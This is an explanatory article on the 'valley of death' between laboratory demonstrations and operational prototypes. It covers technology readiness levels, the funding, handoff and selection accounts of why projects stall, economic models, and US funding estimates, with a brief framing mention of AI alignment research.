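# The valley of death between laboratory demonstration and operational prototype, in technology and in AI alignment research

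## What the valley of death is

In innovation policy, the valley of death is the stage between a working laboratory demonstration of a technology and a prototype proven in real use. People who use the term hold that many projects stop there, often with a published result that nobody builds at full size or tests in the conditions where it would have to work. US officials concerned with small firms and environmental technology were using the term by the mid-1990s. Writers in other fields have since borrowed it, including Declan Butler, who applied it to medicine in *Translational research* (2008). Alignment methods are techniques for making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or for checking whether it does. They also raise the question of whether laboratory results will lead to something that works in real use, because researchers often test them first on small models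 or artificial tasks rather than on the systems that companies sell.

The Post-it note is a classic example, described in *Crossing the Valley of Death*, an article in the magazine of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). In 1968 Spencer Silver, a chemist at 3M, made an adhesive that held paper lightly and peeled away clean. It worked, but nobody had a use for it, and people at 3M considered it a failed product. Some years later Art Fry, a 3M engineer who was allowed to spend part of his time on his own ideas, used the adhesive to make bookmarks that stayed in place and came away easily. 3M began selling the notes across the United States in 1980, twelve years after Silver's discovery. If the adhesive had stayed on the shelf, there would be no story to tell, so cases like this can't show how often a good technology goes to waste.

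### Technology readiness levels

People usually measure this stretch of development with NASA's technology readiness levels (TRLs), which rate how mature a technology is. According to the National Academies' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels*, the scale had seven levels when NASA introduced it in the 1980s and later grew to nine.

| Level | What the developers have | Where they have tried it |
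|---|---|---|
| 1 | A report of the basic principles | Nowhere yet |
| 2 | A concept or application, still speculative | Nowhere yet |
| 3 | Experimental proof of the concept | Laboratory |
| 4 | Components that work together in a rough assembly (a "breadboard") | Laboratory |
| 5 | Components or a breadboard closer to the real article | A relevant environment, one with the stresses that matter |
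| 6 | A model or prototype of the system or a major part of it | A relevant environment |
| 7 | A prototype of the system | The operational environment, which for NASA is space |
| 8 | The finished system | Qualification tests |
| 9 | The finished system | Real missions |

The valley usually lies between about level 4 and level 7, though writers differ on the boundaries. Mahan, in *Why Federal and University Technologies Plateau at TRL 3*, an article for the company FedTech, writes that technologies stall between levels 3 and 6.

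The test setting changes first. In a 1995 white paper that the National Academies reproduce, John Mankins of NASA illustrates level 4 with a new control algorithm for aircraft electronics. Engineers run it partly on a computer and partly on a bench with a real component, such as a fibre-optic gyroscope, and feed it simulated signals from an imaginary vehicle. At level 7, a controller of this kind would have to steer an actual vehicle. The engineers would no longer choose the inputs, and the controller would also have to handle faults in any other part of the vehicle.

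Development costs rise as the technology being built gets closer to the final product. The U.S. Small Business Administration's *Bridging The Valley of Death* (1994), a study of small firms that developed environmental technology, divides the path from idea to sales into six stages. Most of the increase comes from what has to be built at each stage. A proof of concept is a rough working model, possibly below full size. A pilot has to be good enough to test performance and production needs. The prototype is a full-scale, fully operational model, as close to the final production design as its builders can make it. After it comes a limited production run for outside testers, for instance to win a government permit. The size of the increase depends on the field. *Bridging the Valley of Death* (Murphy and Edwards, 2003), a paper by an analyst at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory and a venture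 capital investor, estimated that a million dollars could often take a software idea a long way towards the market, while energy ventures often needed ten to a hundred times as much.

The work also calls for different people. A scientist with a good bench result may know little about manufacturing tolerances, permits or customers. In a 1993 trade survey cited by the Small Business Administration, venture capital firms said lack of experienced management was their top reason for turning down environmental technology deals. Murphy and Edwards list management teams full of researchers among the reasons investors avoid young energy companies.

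Last, the organisation in charge has to change, or become a different sort of organisation. Under NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, completing level 1 requires a peer-reviewed publication, which any university can produce. In the version of the scale in the National Academies' *A Constrained Space Exploration Technology Program* (2008), completing level 9 requires documented results from an actual mission, which only a mission operator has. Between these levels, the technology passes from the group that developed it to one that will build, buy or use it. This is called transition, and individual programmes define it differently.

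### Where the phrase comes from

The Small Business Administration was using the phrase by December 1994, in the study for the Environmental Protection Agency described above, though older uses may well exist. Its study team described a firm that at first relies on its founders' unpaid labour, their savings, money from family and friends, and research grants. These sources usually run out before the firm has a final model. Demonstration then costs far more than the earlier work, and government pays for little of it. Investors and customers prefer to wait until a demonstration has succeeded, so the firm has trouble raising the money to carry one out.

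The study has "financing" in its subtitle, but the team attributed much of the trouble to other causes. Regulators issued permits site by site across 200 to 300 districts, and each district could require its own tests. The team warned that no remedy on its list would work while such problems persisted. It also surveyed twenty active small-business lenders, and fourteen had never received a loan application from a developer of environmental technology. Twenty lenders are too few to be conclusive, but their answers are some evidence against the idea that banks were turning away many inventors.

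Two years later, *Surviving the "valley of death"* (Frank, Sink, Mynatt and colleagues, 1996), a journal article, used the phrase for the funding gap in new technology development and compared how the environmental and pharmaceutical industries got through it. The phrase reached the centre of American science policy in 1998. Vernon Ehlers, a physicist and congressman, led a study of national science policy at the request of the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and the full House approved it that October, according to the National Academies. Ehlers (1998) describes a widening gap between federally funded basic research and industry-funded applied research and development, and adds that this gap "has been referred to as" the Valley of Death, which suggests that the phrase was already in circulation. Later speakers still credited him with it, including Wessner (2005) in testimony to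 the Senate.

Ehlers opposed direct federal funding to bridge the valley. He argued that it would take money from basic research that no other funder would replace, and would still be too small to close the gap "in any significant way". He said the market was the best selector of new technologies. He proposed a permanent tax credit for research, lighter taxes and regulation for start-ups, partnerships led by the states, and moving young scientists from universities into companies.

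### The Darwinian Sea

The fullest early treatment came four years later in *Between Invention and Innovation* (Branscomb and Auerswald, 2002), a report for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, which then gave grants for risky early-stage technology. Lewis Branscomb, a former chief scientist of IBM, and the economist Philip Auerswald ran three workshops with inventors, investors and officials, and commissioned interviews with corporate managers and venture capitalists. *Between Invention and Innovation* divides the path to market into five stages (basic research, proof of concept, early-stage technology development, product development, and production) and places the critical gap in the third.

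That stage begins with what practitioners call "proof of principle", when a team shows in a research setting that a model of a possible product can do its job. It ends with "reduction to practice", when the team has a working model that meets fixed specifications and is made by processes much like those of full production. This corresponds roughly to moving from TRL 3 or 4 to TRL 6 or 7. The match is loose because a TRL covers only whether the technology works and in what setting, not its cost or the demand for it, while reduction to practice also requires a credible cost estimate so that investors can judge the business case. Many interviewees also found the five stages too tidy, since real projects loop back, run along parallel tracks and depend on work outside the company.

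According to Gerald Adolph, a consultant at one of the workshops, a project enters the valley when it costs enough for management to ask what it will get for the money, but the work is still too early for anyone to answer. If someone can already answer when management asks, the project has crossed the valley.

Branscomb and Auerswald disliked the image of a valley of death because it suggests a barren desert. They saw the space between research and business as crowded, with "big fish and little fish contending" and the creative, agile and persistent surviving, so they proposed calling it the Darwinian Sea. The desert image implies that projects die for lack of resources and that the remedy is to supply them. In a sea full of competitors, most projects would fail even if resources were plentiful, so a high failure rate is not by itself a sign that something has gone wrong.

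They named three difficulties at this stage. First, few academic scientists or the agencies that fund them have reason to take on the long, costly work of turning a principle into a product. Second, technologists and investors have different training and different things to lose, and they have trouble trusting one another. Third, money is plentiful for the first demonstration and again for a market-ready prototype, but few sources fund the work in between. Participants at two of the workshops added that time, information and capable people were as scarce as money. Jeff Sohl, who studied angel investors (wealthy individuals who back young companies), reported an information gap in which investors had capital but could not find enough good projects.

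Branscomb and Auerswald concluded that investors had plenty of private capital to invest, but that matching it to projects was difficult, which to an inventor "will look like a funding gap". They cautioned that both workshops took place in early 2001, before venture investment fell sharply, and that investors might have complained less about a shortage of projects a year later.

Good ideas can fail in the Darwinian Sea. Branscomb and Auerswald thought the markets for early-stage risk capital were inefficient. Their follow-up article, *Valleys of Death and Darwinian Seas* (Auerswald and Branscomb, 2003), explored the hypothesis that unequal information, differing motives and gaps between institutions systematically deter private investors, in which case some good ideas would fail for lack of investment. *A Policy Framed Analysis of the Valley of Death* (Ferguson, 2014), a thesis on American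 university inventions, came close to reading the image as a claim that the right ideas survive. It concluded that many inventions die of "natural market causes" and not of a funding shortfall as such.

### Three gaps under one name

The subject here is the gap from laboratory to prototype, but writers use the same name for two others.

One valley of death lies between prototype and purchase. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, examined large energy demonstration projects in *Across the "Second Valley of Death"* (2017). The word "second" implies an earlier one. By the second valley, the technology has a working prototype, but it may not be affordable, reliable and practical enough for investors to back at commercial scale. At the launch, titled *Crossing the Valley of Death* (2017), ITIF dropped the "second" and called the gap between prototype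 and commercialisation the valley of death.

The other valley of death is one that companies face. Murphy and Edwards describe a "cash flow valley of death", the months or years in which a start-up spends heavily and earns nothing. Their chart shows public funding dropping sharply once the technology exists, while venture capitalists prefer to invest after solid first sales. The firm's need for cash is greatest in between. A company can run out of money in this period even if its technology already works in the field, and the technology can survive the company's failure.

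Applying evidence about one gap to another therefore requires an argument. Murphy and Edwards quote a finding by the economists Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner that ninety per cent of new ventures that fail to attract venture capital close within three years. The figure does not show how many of these firms had a working laboratory demonstration. It also does not distinguish firms that closed because they lacked investment from firms that investors avoided because they were likely to close.

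### Three accounts of why projects stop

Explanations of the gap between laboratory and prototype fall into three groups, and each predicts a different sort of stalled project.

On the funding account, projects stop because nobody finances the middle stage, even though it would be worth its cost. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Financing the Missing Middle* applies this view to American energy technology. A project stalled for this reason has a sound demonstration, a plan and budget for the next test, and a user who would want the result at the expected price. It lacks the money for the test, and a grant would restart it.

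On the handoff account, projects stop because no organisation is responsible for the middle stage or has reason to accept the result. Murphy and Edwards make a similar point when they write that neither public nor private funders think the transition stage is theirs to finance. In such cases the laboratory has finished its task by its own standards and moved on, and the potential user has assigned nobody to receive the technology. A grant to the laboratory would produce a better prototype, but there would still be nobody to receive it. The project would restart when someone with authority in the receiving organisation took it on.

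According to the selection account, most projects that stop should stop, either because they perform too poorly as tests become more realistic or because nobody needs them, for example when a cheaper rival already does the job. On this account, the people who declined to support these projects had examined them most closely, and more funding would only delay the projects' end.

In all three cases the inventor will truthfully report a lack of money. A single history rarely settles which account is right, even with hindsight. 3M had the means to develop Silver's adhesive, and its managers had fair grounds for shelving a glue that barely stuck, as the selection account predicts. But the glue could become a product without any improvement. It needed someone with the time to look for a use, and nobody had that job until Fry took up the glue.

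## Economic and organisational theories of the gap

Economists had explained weak private spending on research long before anyone spoke of a valley of death. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that free markets would put too little into invention because it is risky, because inventors capture only part of the benefit, and because people can reuse knowledge endlessly. He expected the shortfall to be worst for basic research. Most versions of the funding account apply the same reasoning to the stage between laboratory demonstration and operational prototype, and add that outsiders find technical risk hard to judge and that prototypes cost more than laboratory work.

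### Why an investor turns down a worthwhile project

An investor who captures only part of a technology's benefit may refuse to fund a prototype that is worth building. Suppose the prototype costs $5 million and has a 30% chance of success. Success would be worth $30 million to society as a whole, but the investor would capture only $12 million of that, because rivals would copy part of the design and customers would pay less than the product was worth to them. The investor would expect to lose $1.4 million (0.3 × $12 million − $5 million) and would refuse, so the project would stop even though society as a whole could expect to gain $4 million (0.3 × $30 million − $5 million).

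If the chance of success were only 10%, society would expect to lose $2 million, so the project ought to stop. The investor would expect to lose $3.8 million and would refuse this project too. With these costs and values, a project is worth doing for society if its chance of success is above about 17%, but it attracts the investor only above about 42%. The funding account is about the projects between those two thresholds. A grant of $1.4 million would bring the investor to break-even on the 30% project. The 10% project would need a grant of $3.8 million and would leave society worse off on average.

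Much therefore depends on a probability that outsiders can't observe. *A Valley of Death in the Innovation Sequence* (Ford, Koutsky and Spiwak, 2007), a study for the US Department of Commerce, traces the consequences. An investor can see the equipment an entrepreneur buys, but not everything else the money is spent on, and has to allow for the possibility that the entrepreneur is diverting some of it. Outside money then costs more than the entrepreneur's own, and the firm invests less than it would if both sides had the same information.

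Investors can learn more about a project by investigating it, but that costs money they won't get back. The economist Josh Lerner, whom Ford and colleagues quote, wrote in 1998 that venture capitalists have to scrutinise each firm so closely that one person typically handles no more than a dozen investments. Small deals aren't worth that much time, so a prototype can cost too much for the grants and savings that paid for the laboratory work and still be too small for a venture fund. In a 2000 guide, the Department of Energy also told inventors to expect venture capitalists to want ten times their money back within five years, or about 60% a year. The project in the example would return only 2.4 times the investment even if it were certain to succeed.

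### The Phoenix Center model

These obstacles explain low investment but not a valley, because risk and ignorance should deter investors at least as much at the start, where Arrow expected the worst shortfall. Ford and colleagues, writing for the Phoenix Center, a think tank, therefore asked why money should be scarcer in the middle than on either side. The economist Randy Beard helped them formulate a model, which they later published in a journal as *A Valley of Death in the innovation sequence* (Beard, Ford and colleagues, 2009).

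The model has three stages: basic research, a feasibility stage, and commercial production. One entrepreneur takes a project through all three with money from a single investor, and earns a fixed value V only if every stage succeeds. Each stage has a cost I, an interest rate r and a chance of success P, and the entrepreneur knows all of them before starting. The sensible way to decide is to work backwards. Paying for stage 3 makes sense if

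V > I₃(1 + r₃)/P₃

Before stage 2, the value has to cover both remaining stages:

V > I₃(1 + r₃)/P₃ + I₂(1 + r₂)/(P₂P₃)

Before stage 1, the entrepreneur adds a third cost, I₁(1 + r₁)/(P₁P₂P₃). The test at each stage includes every cost in the next stage's test plus one more, so any project worth starting is also worth continuing if the research succeeds. If stage 2 becomes riskier or more expensive, entrepreneurs who foresee this don't start the projects it makes unprofitable, rather than abandoning them after stage 1.

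Ford and colleagues say a valley of death exists when socially beneficial projects cannot get funding at stage 2. A project is socially beneficial if a planner who counted everyone's gains would pay for it. In their model, a valley can appear only when somebody pays for stage 1 without regard to what private investors will do at stage 2. They call this "noneconomic" investment, but don't mean the term as criticism. Government is their main example, but they also mention universities, inventors who run up credit card debt on hopeless ideas, and company researchers whose interests differ from their employer's.

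They illustrated the argument with 1,000 imaginary projects whose costs, values and chances of success they drew at random.

| Who decides | Projects funded at stage 1 | At stage 2 | At stage 3 | Finished innovations | Share of beneficial projects funded at stage 2, after success at stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planner at every stage | 834 | 164 | 72 | 53 | 100% |
| Profit-seeking investors at every stage | 342 | 81 | 38 | 27 | 100% |
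| The same investors, with dearer money at stage 2 | 327 | 78 | 36 | 25 | 100% |
| A public funder at stage 1, profit-seeking investors afterwards | 834 | 118 | 52 | 38 | 72% |

In this example, the public funder raises the number of innovations from 27 to 38 but also creates a valley. Investors don't fund 46 of the 164 projects that pass stage 1, and a planner who continued those projects would have got 15 more innovations. In slides on the model, the Phoenix Center says that reallocating public funds can shrink the valley. Shrinking it doesn't necessarily increase innovation, though. If the public funder withdrew, the valley would disappear, but the number of innovations would fall back to 27.

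The conclusion depends heavily on the definition. When funding becomes more expensive at stage 2, fifteen projects never start. Their inventors would reasonably blame the middle stage, but this does not count as a valley in the model because no successful research is left stranded. Under this definition, a valley also requires a gap between private and social value. If investors captured the whole benefit, they would continue every project that the public funder had rightly begun. Ford and colleagues accept this, treating risk and uncaptured benefits as necessary but not sufficient for a valley.

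Poor foresight can also strand an entrepreneur, even when no subsidy is involved. The entrepreneur may underestimate the cost of a prototype, or investors may lose their money in a crash halfway through. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that discoveries can be accidental, as with 3M's weak glue, but reply that expectations, not accidents, motivate investment. That defends their account of why people start projects, but there may still be no one willing to pay for the next step after an unexpected discovery.

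Two further assumptions affect how the model bears on the other accounts. The first is that one entrepreneur stays with the project throughout, so the technology never passes to another organisation and the model can't test the handoff account. The second is that the public funder backs only projects that are worthwhile for society. Real agencies also pay for research that nobody expects to become a product, and investors may well be right not to continue that research.

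### Where investors put their expertise

Ford and colleagues describe a second way public money can widen the valley. They model the path from science to market as a line from basic research to commercial production, with an intermediate stage between them. An investor chooses a point on the line at which to build expertise, and charges a premium that grows with the square of the distance from that point to the project. The cheapest point is the average of the three stages' positions, weighted by how much money each stage is likely to need. If government pays for all the basic research, that stage drops out of the average and investors build their expertise closer to the market.

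In an illustrative case, the stages cost $1 million, $5 million and $20 million, stage 2 sits halfway along the line, and stages 1 and 2 have success rates of 30% and 50%. The study's formula puts investors 68% of the way along the line at first. After government takes over stage 1, they move to 83%, and the premium on the middle stage more than triples. The effect can also run the other way. If only 1% of stage 1 projects succeed, investors start close to the basic research end, and the same subsidy moves them slightly nearer to the middle.

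An investor could also build expertise in the middle stage, but Ford and colleagues doubt that many would find it worthwhile. A feasibility project involves both scientific and commercial uncertainty, so an investor has to pay for both kinds of knowledge, often for a smaller deal than one at the commercial stage.

They suggest testing these ideas by comparing industries. Valleys should be worse where government pays for more of the early research, and milder where an investor who investigates one project learns something useful about the next. They give pharmaceuticals as an example of an industry generally thought to have no valley. This fits poorly with the main prediction, because the US government pays for a great deal of biomedical research. What drug investors learn from one project might help them enough with the next to offset the effect of government funding. The industry may also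 have a valley after all, as Butler's use of the term for medicine suggests.

### Why nobody takes over

According to the handoff account, researchers and users both have good reasons to avoid the middle stage. Researchers build careers on new results, and a tenth trial showing that a device still works in cold or dust takes months and adds little to a publication list. That trial may matter more to the user than the original discovery. A plant manager who installs an unproven part will get the blame if it stops the production line, but only modest credit if it works slightly better than the old one.

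The same split exists inside companies. Markham's 2002 article, quoted by Ford and colleagues, described technical and commercial staff who each value results that the other side dismisses. Robert Frosch, who ran research at General Motors from 1982 to 1994, thought no organisation could remove the problem entirely. Researchers from different fields need to sit together to combine what they know, but they also need to sit with the operating business to learn what it wants. Either arrangement loses some of the benefit of the other.

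Budgets reinforce the division. A research budget pays to find out whether something can work, while an operating budget pays for things that already do. A field trial of a prototype fits neither description, so the managers of both budgets can refuse to fund it while following their rules. Even when a user is convinced, the money may have to wait for the next planning round, as it often does in the defence budget cycle, and by then the team that built the prototype may have moved to other work.

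Each additional party that has to agree makes it less likely that a laboratory demonstration will become an operational prototype. Suppose a laboratory must release its staff, a test site must grant access and a buyer must commit to a trial, and each says yes 70% of the time. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all three agree is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. A grant that guaranteed the laboratory's part would raise this only to 49%. If one manager who says yes 70% of the time made all three decisions together, the chance would be 70%, about double the original figure.

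Real decisions are seldom independent. If all three parties rely on the same test report, they will tend to reach the same decision, and the share of projects that all three approve moves back towards 70%. Requiring several approvals can also help filter out bad projects. If each party independently approves 70% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, 34% of the good projects get through and fewer than 1% of the bad. That benefit disappears when the refusals have nothing to do with quality, for example because the test site was fully booked.

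### The decline of the corporate laboratory

Some large companies used to avoid the handoff by doing all the stages themselves. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora and Belenzon, 2023) dates the heyday of the corporate laboratory from the 1930s to the 1980s. At Bell Labs, physicists worked on the transistor alongside metallurgists who had learned to purify semiconductors while making radar parts during the Second World War. The transistor would not have succeeded commercially without the methods their colleagues there developed for refining the material and growing the crystals. Arora and Belenzon find the same arrangement at Google, one of the companies where industrial research still flourishes. To build Google Translate, software engineers converted the researchers' code, hardware engineers modified chips, and database engineers managed the data.

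Many other companies have withdrawn from research. DuPont's scientists published 749 articles in 1994 and 245 in 2015, while the company's annual US patents more than doubled between 1994 and 2012. Across American business, basic and applied research fell from about 30% of research and development spending in 1985 to under 20% in 2015. This decline suggests a change in what companies want from their laboratories, although total spending grew, so the absolute amount of research may not have fallen.

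Arora and Belenzon offer two reasons for the decline of the corporate laboratory. The first is that rivals' use of a company's published research, judging by patent citations, grew faster between 1985 and 2015 than the company's own use of it. The second is that the federal government changed how it awarded contracts. During the Cold War, a company that won a research race could often expect the production contract as well. But non-competitive production contracts fell from nearly 60% of federal procurement contracts in 1980 to around 30% by the mid-1990s, so a company that did the research had less assurance of the sale. *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) adds that universities helped create and later end the corporate laboratory. They trained the scientists who staffed it, and later their research gave rise to start-ups whose inventions companies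 could use instead of doing their own research.

In the system that replaced it, universities do the research, start-ups develop the inventions, and large companies buy the start-ups or their products. This can work very well, as it did with mRNA vaccines. University of Pennsylvania researchers did some of the foundational work, start-ups including BioNTech and Moderna developed ways to deliver the vaccines, and Pfizer had the capacity to test, make and distribute one.

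*The missing middle* (Arora, Fosfuri and Rønde, 2024) argues that the division of labour between start-ups and established firms works less well for inventions that are difficult both technically and commercially. In its model, start-ups are better at solving technical problems and established firms at solving commercial ones. A start-up can't settle complete terms with its eventual buyer in advance, because it is uncertain which firm will be the best buyer. According to Arora and Belenzon, this puts start-ups in a weak bargaining position, and those in fields such as materials and clean energy keep only a small share of the value they create. Their position gets worse as companies close their laboratories and fewer capable buyers remain.

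This connects the handoff account to the funding account. The $12 million that the investor captured in the worked example depends partly on who is available to buy the technology and on what terms. If poor bargaining cuts that amount to $8 million, the expected loss grows from $1.4 million to $2.6 million, though neither the technology nor its value to society has changed. The project then looks short of money because of a problem with the sale.

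Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) later tested the argument in *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem and the challenge of translating science* by counting how often patents cite scientific papers. Citations to novel science fell, and the fall correlated with large firms' withdrawal from research. But they rose in fields that venture-backed start-ups had entered, mostly the life sciences and information technology. Chemicals and materials science had lost the large firms without gaining the start-ups. The results fit the theory, but they come from largely the same group of economists and don't show that closing laboratories caused the fall. A patent citation also shows only that an invention drew on a paper, not that anyone put a prototype into use.

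Arora and his co-authors now favour different remedies for different sectors. According to the Fuqua School of Business's *The New Architecture of American Innovation*, they want policymakers to nurture the few surviving world-class corporate laboratories and to experiment in sectors where the path from science to commerce is most fragile.

### The case for letting projects stop

A successful laboratory demonstration can be weak evidence that a technology will work in use. Suppose only 25 of 1,000 laboratory ideas would work in real conditions, and 80% of those 25 produce a successful demonstration. Suppose 20% of the others do too, because researchers choose favourable conditions and report their best attempts. There would then be 20 sound demonstrations and 195 misleading ones. A technology picked from these 215 has about a 9% chance of working, and at the costs in the worked example society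 would lose money by building the prototype. If 100 of the 1,000 ideas were sound, the chance would be 31% and the prototype would be worth building, although the inventor's demonstration would look the same.

High failure rates also fit the selection account, since a well-run system tries many ideas while they are cheap and drops most of them before they become expensive. Even the planner in the Phoenix Center's example, who counted every benefit and never ran short of money, got only 53 innovations from 834 projects. In the version with a public funder at stage 1, 796 projects stop, 46 because investors refuse to pay at stage 2 and the rest because they fail. The numbers are invented, but they show that counting every stopped project as a wasted opportunity could be badly misleading.

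Competing products also keep improving while developers build a prototype, so even a new battery that works must beat the batteries on sale when it launches, rather than the ones its inventors compared it with. Investors and companies have reason to judge carefully, because they lose money if they back a failure and miss out on gains if they reject a success.

However, they judge only whether a project will pay them, which doesn't settle whether it should go ahead. The investor in the worked example refused both the 30% project and the 10% project, although society would have gained from one and lost from the other. A refusal is good evidence that a project won't pay the investor, but showing that the project should have stopped requires evidence about how well the technology performed and whether anyone needed it.

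### Observations that would separate the accounts

Researchers can distinguish between the accounts by changing one condition at a time, or by finding out what happened to a technology after its development stopped. For each account, the table shows what one would expect to find if it were the main explanation.

| Observation | Funding account | Handoff account | Selection account |
|---|---|---|---|
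| Some of a group of similar projects receive money for a prototype | The funded projects reach real use more often | The funded projects produce better prototypes, but few more reach real use | The funded projects last longer, then mostly stop |
| A user appoints someone to take over results, with no extra money for development | Little change | More projects reach real use | Little change |
| Investors suddenly have more to spend | More projects reach real use | Little change | More prototypes, with a higher failure rate |
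| The moment at which projects stop | When the grant runs out, before the next test | After a good test, while the developers wait for a user to decide | After a poor test, or when a better rival appears |
| Independent testers try out stopped projects in realistic conditions | Many work well enough | Many work well enough | Most fall short, or meet no need |

Comparing funded projects with similar unfunded ones is the most practical of these tests, but the result can be hard to interpret. A grant may help because it pays for a prototype, or because private investors take it as a sign that experts have approved the project. In the second case, the firm lacked credibility more than cash, and a cheap certificate might have helped as much. Sales are also an imperfect measure of success, because they show that customers were willing to pay but don't capture the benefits to everyone else that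 justified public funding.

The causes can also combine. Suppose a grant leads to real use only where a user is ready to take over the technology, and only one project in five has such a user. A study of all the projects would find a small average effect, which could look like support for the selection account. Splitting the results by whether a user had committed in advance would show that the effect was concentrated in the projects with a committed user.

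Retesting stopped projects would give the most direct evidence on the selection account, but someone would have to fund tests that nobody wanted to fund originally. It also would not distinguish between the other two accounts, since both imply that sound technologies go unused. A cheaper approach is to trace technologies that stopped in one organisation and restarted in another, and check whether the new owner brought more money, had a use for the technology, or had to improve it first.

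## Measures of funding at each stage

The simplest way to test the funding explanation is to add up the money each stage receives, but official statistics make this hard. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) asks organisations to sort their research spending into basic research, applied research, and development. Turning a laboratory demonstration into an operational prototype can count as applied research or as development, and development also includes new versions of existing products. Anyone who wants a figure for the middle stage has to guess how much of each category belongs to it.

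### Estimates for the United States in 1998

Branscomb and Auerswald made two estimates of American funding for early-stage technology development in 1998, a lower bound based on restrictive criteria and an upper bound based on inclusive ones. They counted companies' work only if it fell outside the core business, so a carmaker's prototype of a better engine would not qualify. They also left out almost all military research.

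| Source of money | All research and venture spending | Floor (share of total) | Ceiling (share of total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporations | $149.7bn | $1.7bn (31%): part of the work in central laboratories | $16.8bn (45%): half of basic research and a third of applied research |
| Angel investors | $20.0bn | $1.5bn (28%): extrapolated from Silicon Valley | $10.0bn (27%): 20,000 start-ups at $500,000 each |
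| Federal government | $72.1bn | $1.4bn (26%): three programmes for early-stage technology | $7.3bn (19%): parts of non-defence research |
| Venture capital | $16.8bn | $0.4bn (7%): the earliest deals in product-based technology | $0.8bn (2%): the same, plus parts of later deals |
| Universities' own funds | $5.0bn | $0.2bn (4%): support for companies founded by staff | $1.8bn (5%): all applied research and development |
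| State governments | $2.3bn | $0.2bn (4%): part of applied research | $0.8bn (2%): all applied research |
| Total | $265.9bn | $5.4bn | $37.5bn |

Branscomb and Auerswald's own chart puts the ceiling at $35.6 billion, apparently because it uses smaller amounts for angel investors and universities.

Corporations, angel investors and the federal government provide much more early-stage funding than venture capitalists do, by both sets of criteria. Only 2% to 5% of venture capital invested in 1998 went to early-stage technology. Most venture capitalists wait to invest until a firm has finished developing its product, so a boom in venture capital is weak evidence that money is reaching the middle stage.

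The high estimate is seven times the low one, and both involve a lot of guesswork. To make the low estimate for corporate funding, Branscomb and Auerswald started with six companies, one of them Finnish, whose central laboratories accounted for an average of 9.4% of research spending. They applied that average to the 200 largest corporate spenders and assumed that 15% of central laboratories' work was early-stage development, a figure Branscomb based partly on his time at IBM.

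The lower estimate for angel investment seems to contain an error. Branscomb and Auerswald cite an estimate that angels in Silicon Valley invest $200 million to $300 million a year. They assume that this is 30% of the national total and that two-thirds of the money goes to product-based technology. Those figures give at most about $0.7 billion, not $1.5 billion. Correcting this would reduce angels' share of the lower estimate for total funding from 28% to about 15%.

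Branscomb and Auerswald trust the shares more than the totals because the shares look similar under both sets of criteria. They acknowledge, though, that the true figure could be near the low estimate for one source and near the high estimate for another. The federal government would supply 65% of the money if its figure were at the high estimate and all the others were at their low estimates, and 4% in the opposite case.

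The range of estimates is too wide to show whether the middle stage, early-stage development, gets less funding than basic research. Companies, the federal government, universities and states together spent about $32 billion on basic research, according to figures that Branscomb and Auerswald collected. Estimates for early-stage development range from about a sixth of that amount to more than the full amount.

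Even a precise total would not prove a funding shortage. Branscomb and Auerswald wrote that economists would need reliable data on both the supply of money and the demand for it, and would have to work out what each project was worth to society. The two had only rough figures for the supply.

### Spending inside large companies

For the same project, consultants from Booz Allen Hamilton interviewed managers at 31 technology companies and eight venture capital firms between July 2001 and January 2002. The managers divided their companies' research budgets for 2000 among four stages, and the team scaled up the answers for each industry. The full results appeared in 2005 in NIST's *Understanding Private-Sector Decision Making for Early-Stage Technology Development*.

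Basic research received almost nothing, the invention stage 4%, early-stage development 9% and product development 86%. This put corporate spending on early-stage development at $13.2 billion, or 7.3% of all the research that American companies paid for. Spending rises at every stage, but most of the money for product development goes to existing lines of business, so an invention outside those lines may get none of it.

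Early-stage development took 33% of research spending in chemicals, 13% in biopharmaceuticals, 11% in electronics, 3% in the car industry and almost none in software. The chemicals figure comes from only two companies, and the car figure from one. The team chose companies largely through existing contacts, and those companies did more research than is normal in their industries, so NIST warns that the $13.2 billion estimate may be too high. The software figure is low partly because the team treated even the most original programs as product development, since executives said these used established languages and tools.

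Managers described heavy pressure to show measurable financial returns. One recalled that Larry Bossidy, his chief executive at AlliedSignal, was uneasy about basic research because he couldn't measure what it would earn. Product development offered quicker and more predictable profits. These companies had money for the middle stage but chose to spend most of it elsewhere. The projects may have been poor, or managers may have judged them by a standard no early project could meet.

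A working technology can also stall inside a rich company. At IBM Research, John Cocke invented the reduced instruction set computer (RISC), a processor design with a small set of simple instructions. IBM's technical executives argued for it, but the product divisions turned it down because it was incompatible with their existing 370 computers. According to NIST, Hewlett-Packard built the first machine designed around RISC, under the former head of the IBM group that had developed it. IBM later sold RISC processors successfully. Compatibility was a real commercial concern, but the case fits the handoff account much better than the funding account.

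### University inventions and industrial money

American politicians usually describe the valley of death as a shortage of money. Ferguson searched the Congressional Record from 1991 to November 2013 and found 84 uses of the phrase in connection with innovation, 61 of them about funding. He compared this belief with NSF data on spending from 1998 to 2011, counting only federally funded research at universities and only research that companies funded themselves in industry. The table shows annual averages in 2005 dollars.

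| | Basic research | Applied research | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | $20.1bn (76%) | $5.2bn (20%) | $1.2bn (4%) |
| Industry | $8.6bn (4%) | $38.1bn (19%) | $159.6bn (77%) |
| Both together | $28.7bn (12%) | $43.4bn (19%) | $160.8bn (69%) |
| University research behind inventions (estimate) | $4.5bn (76%) | $1.2bn (20%) | $0.3bn (4%) |

Ferguson first plotted the percentage of their own spending that universities and industry put into each stage. The university line falls from basic research to development, the industry line rises, and they cross at applied research, which produces the usual picture of a valley between two hills. When he plotted dollars instead, the crossing moved towards basic research, because industry spends almost eight times as much as universities overall.

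Ferguson then narrowed the university figures to research that had led to inventions. University staff reported an average of 14,798 inventions a year to their technology transfer offices, which license inventions to companies. He multiplied this number by the average federal grant, about $397,000, and got roughly $6 billion a year. He divided that total among the stages in the same proportions as all university research. By this estimate, industry outspends universities at every stage.

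Ferguson concluded that the funding difference runs along the whole research spectrum and is not concentrated in the middle. In his view, companies pass over most university inventions because the expected return is too low, and the lack of development money reflects that judgement.

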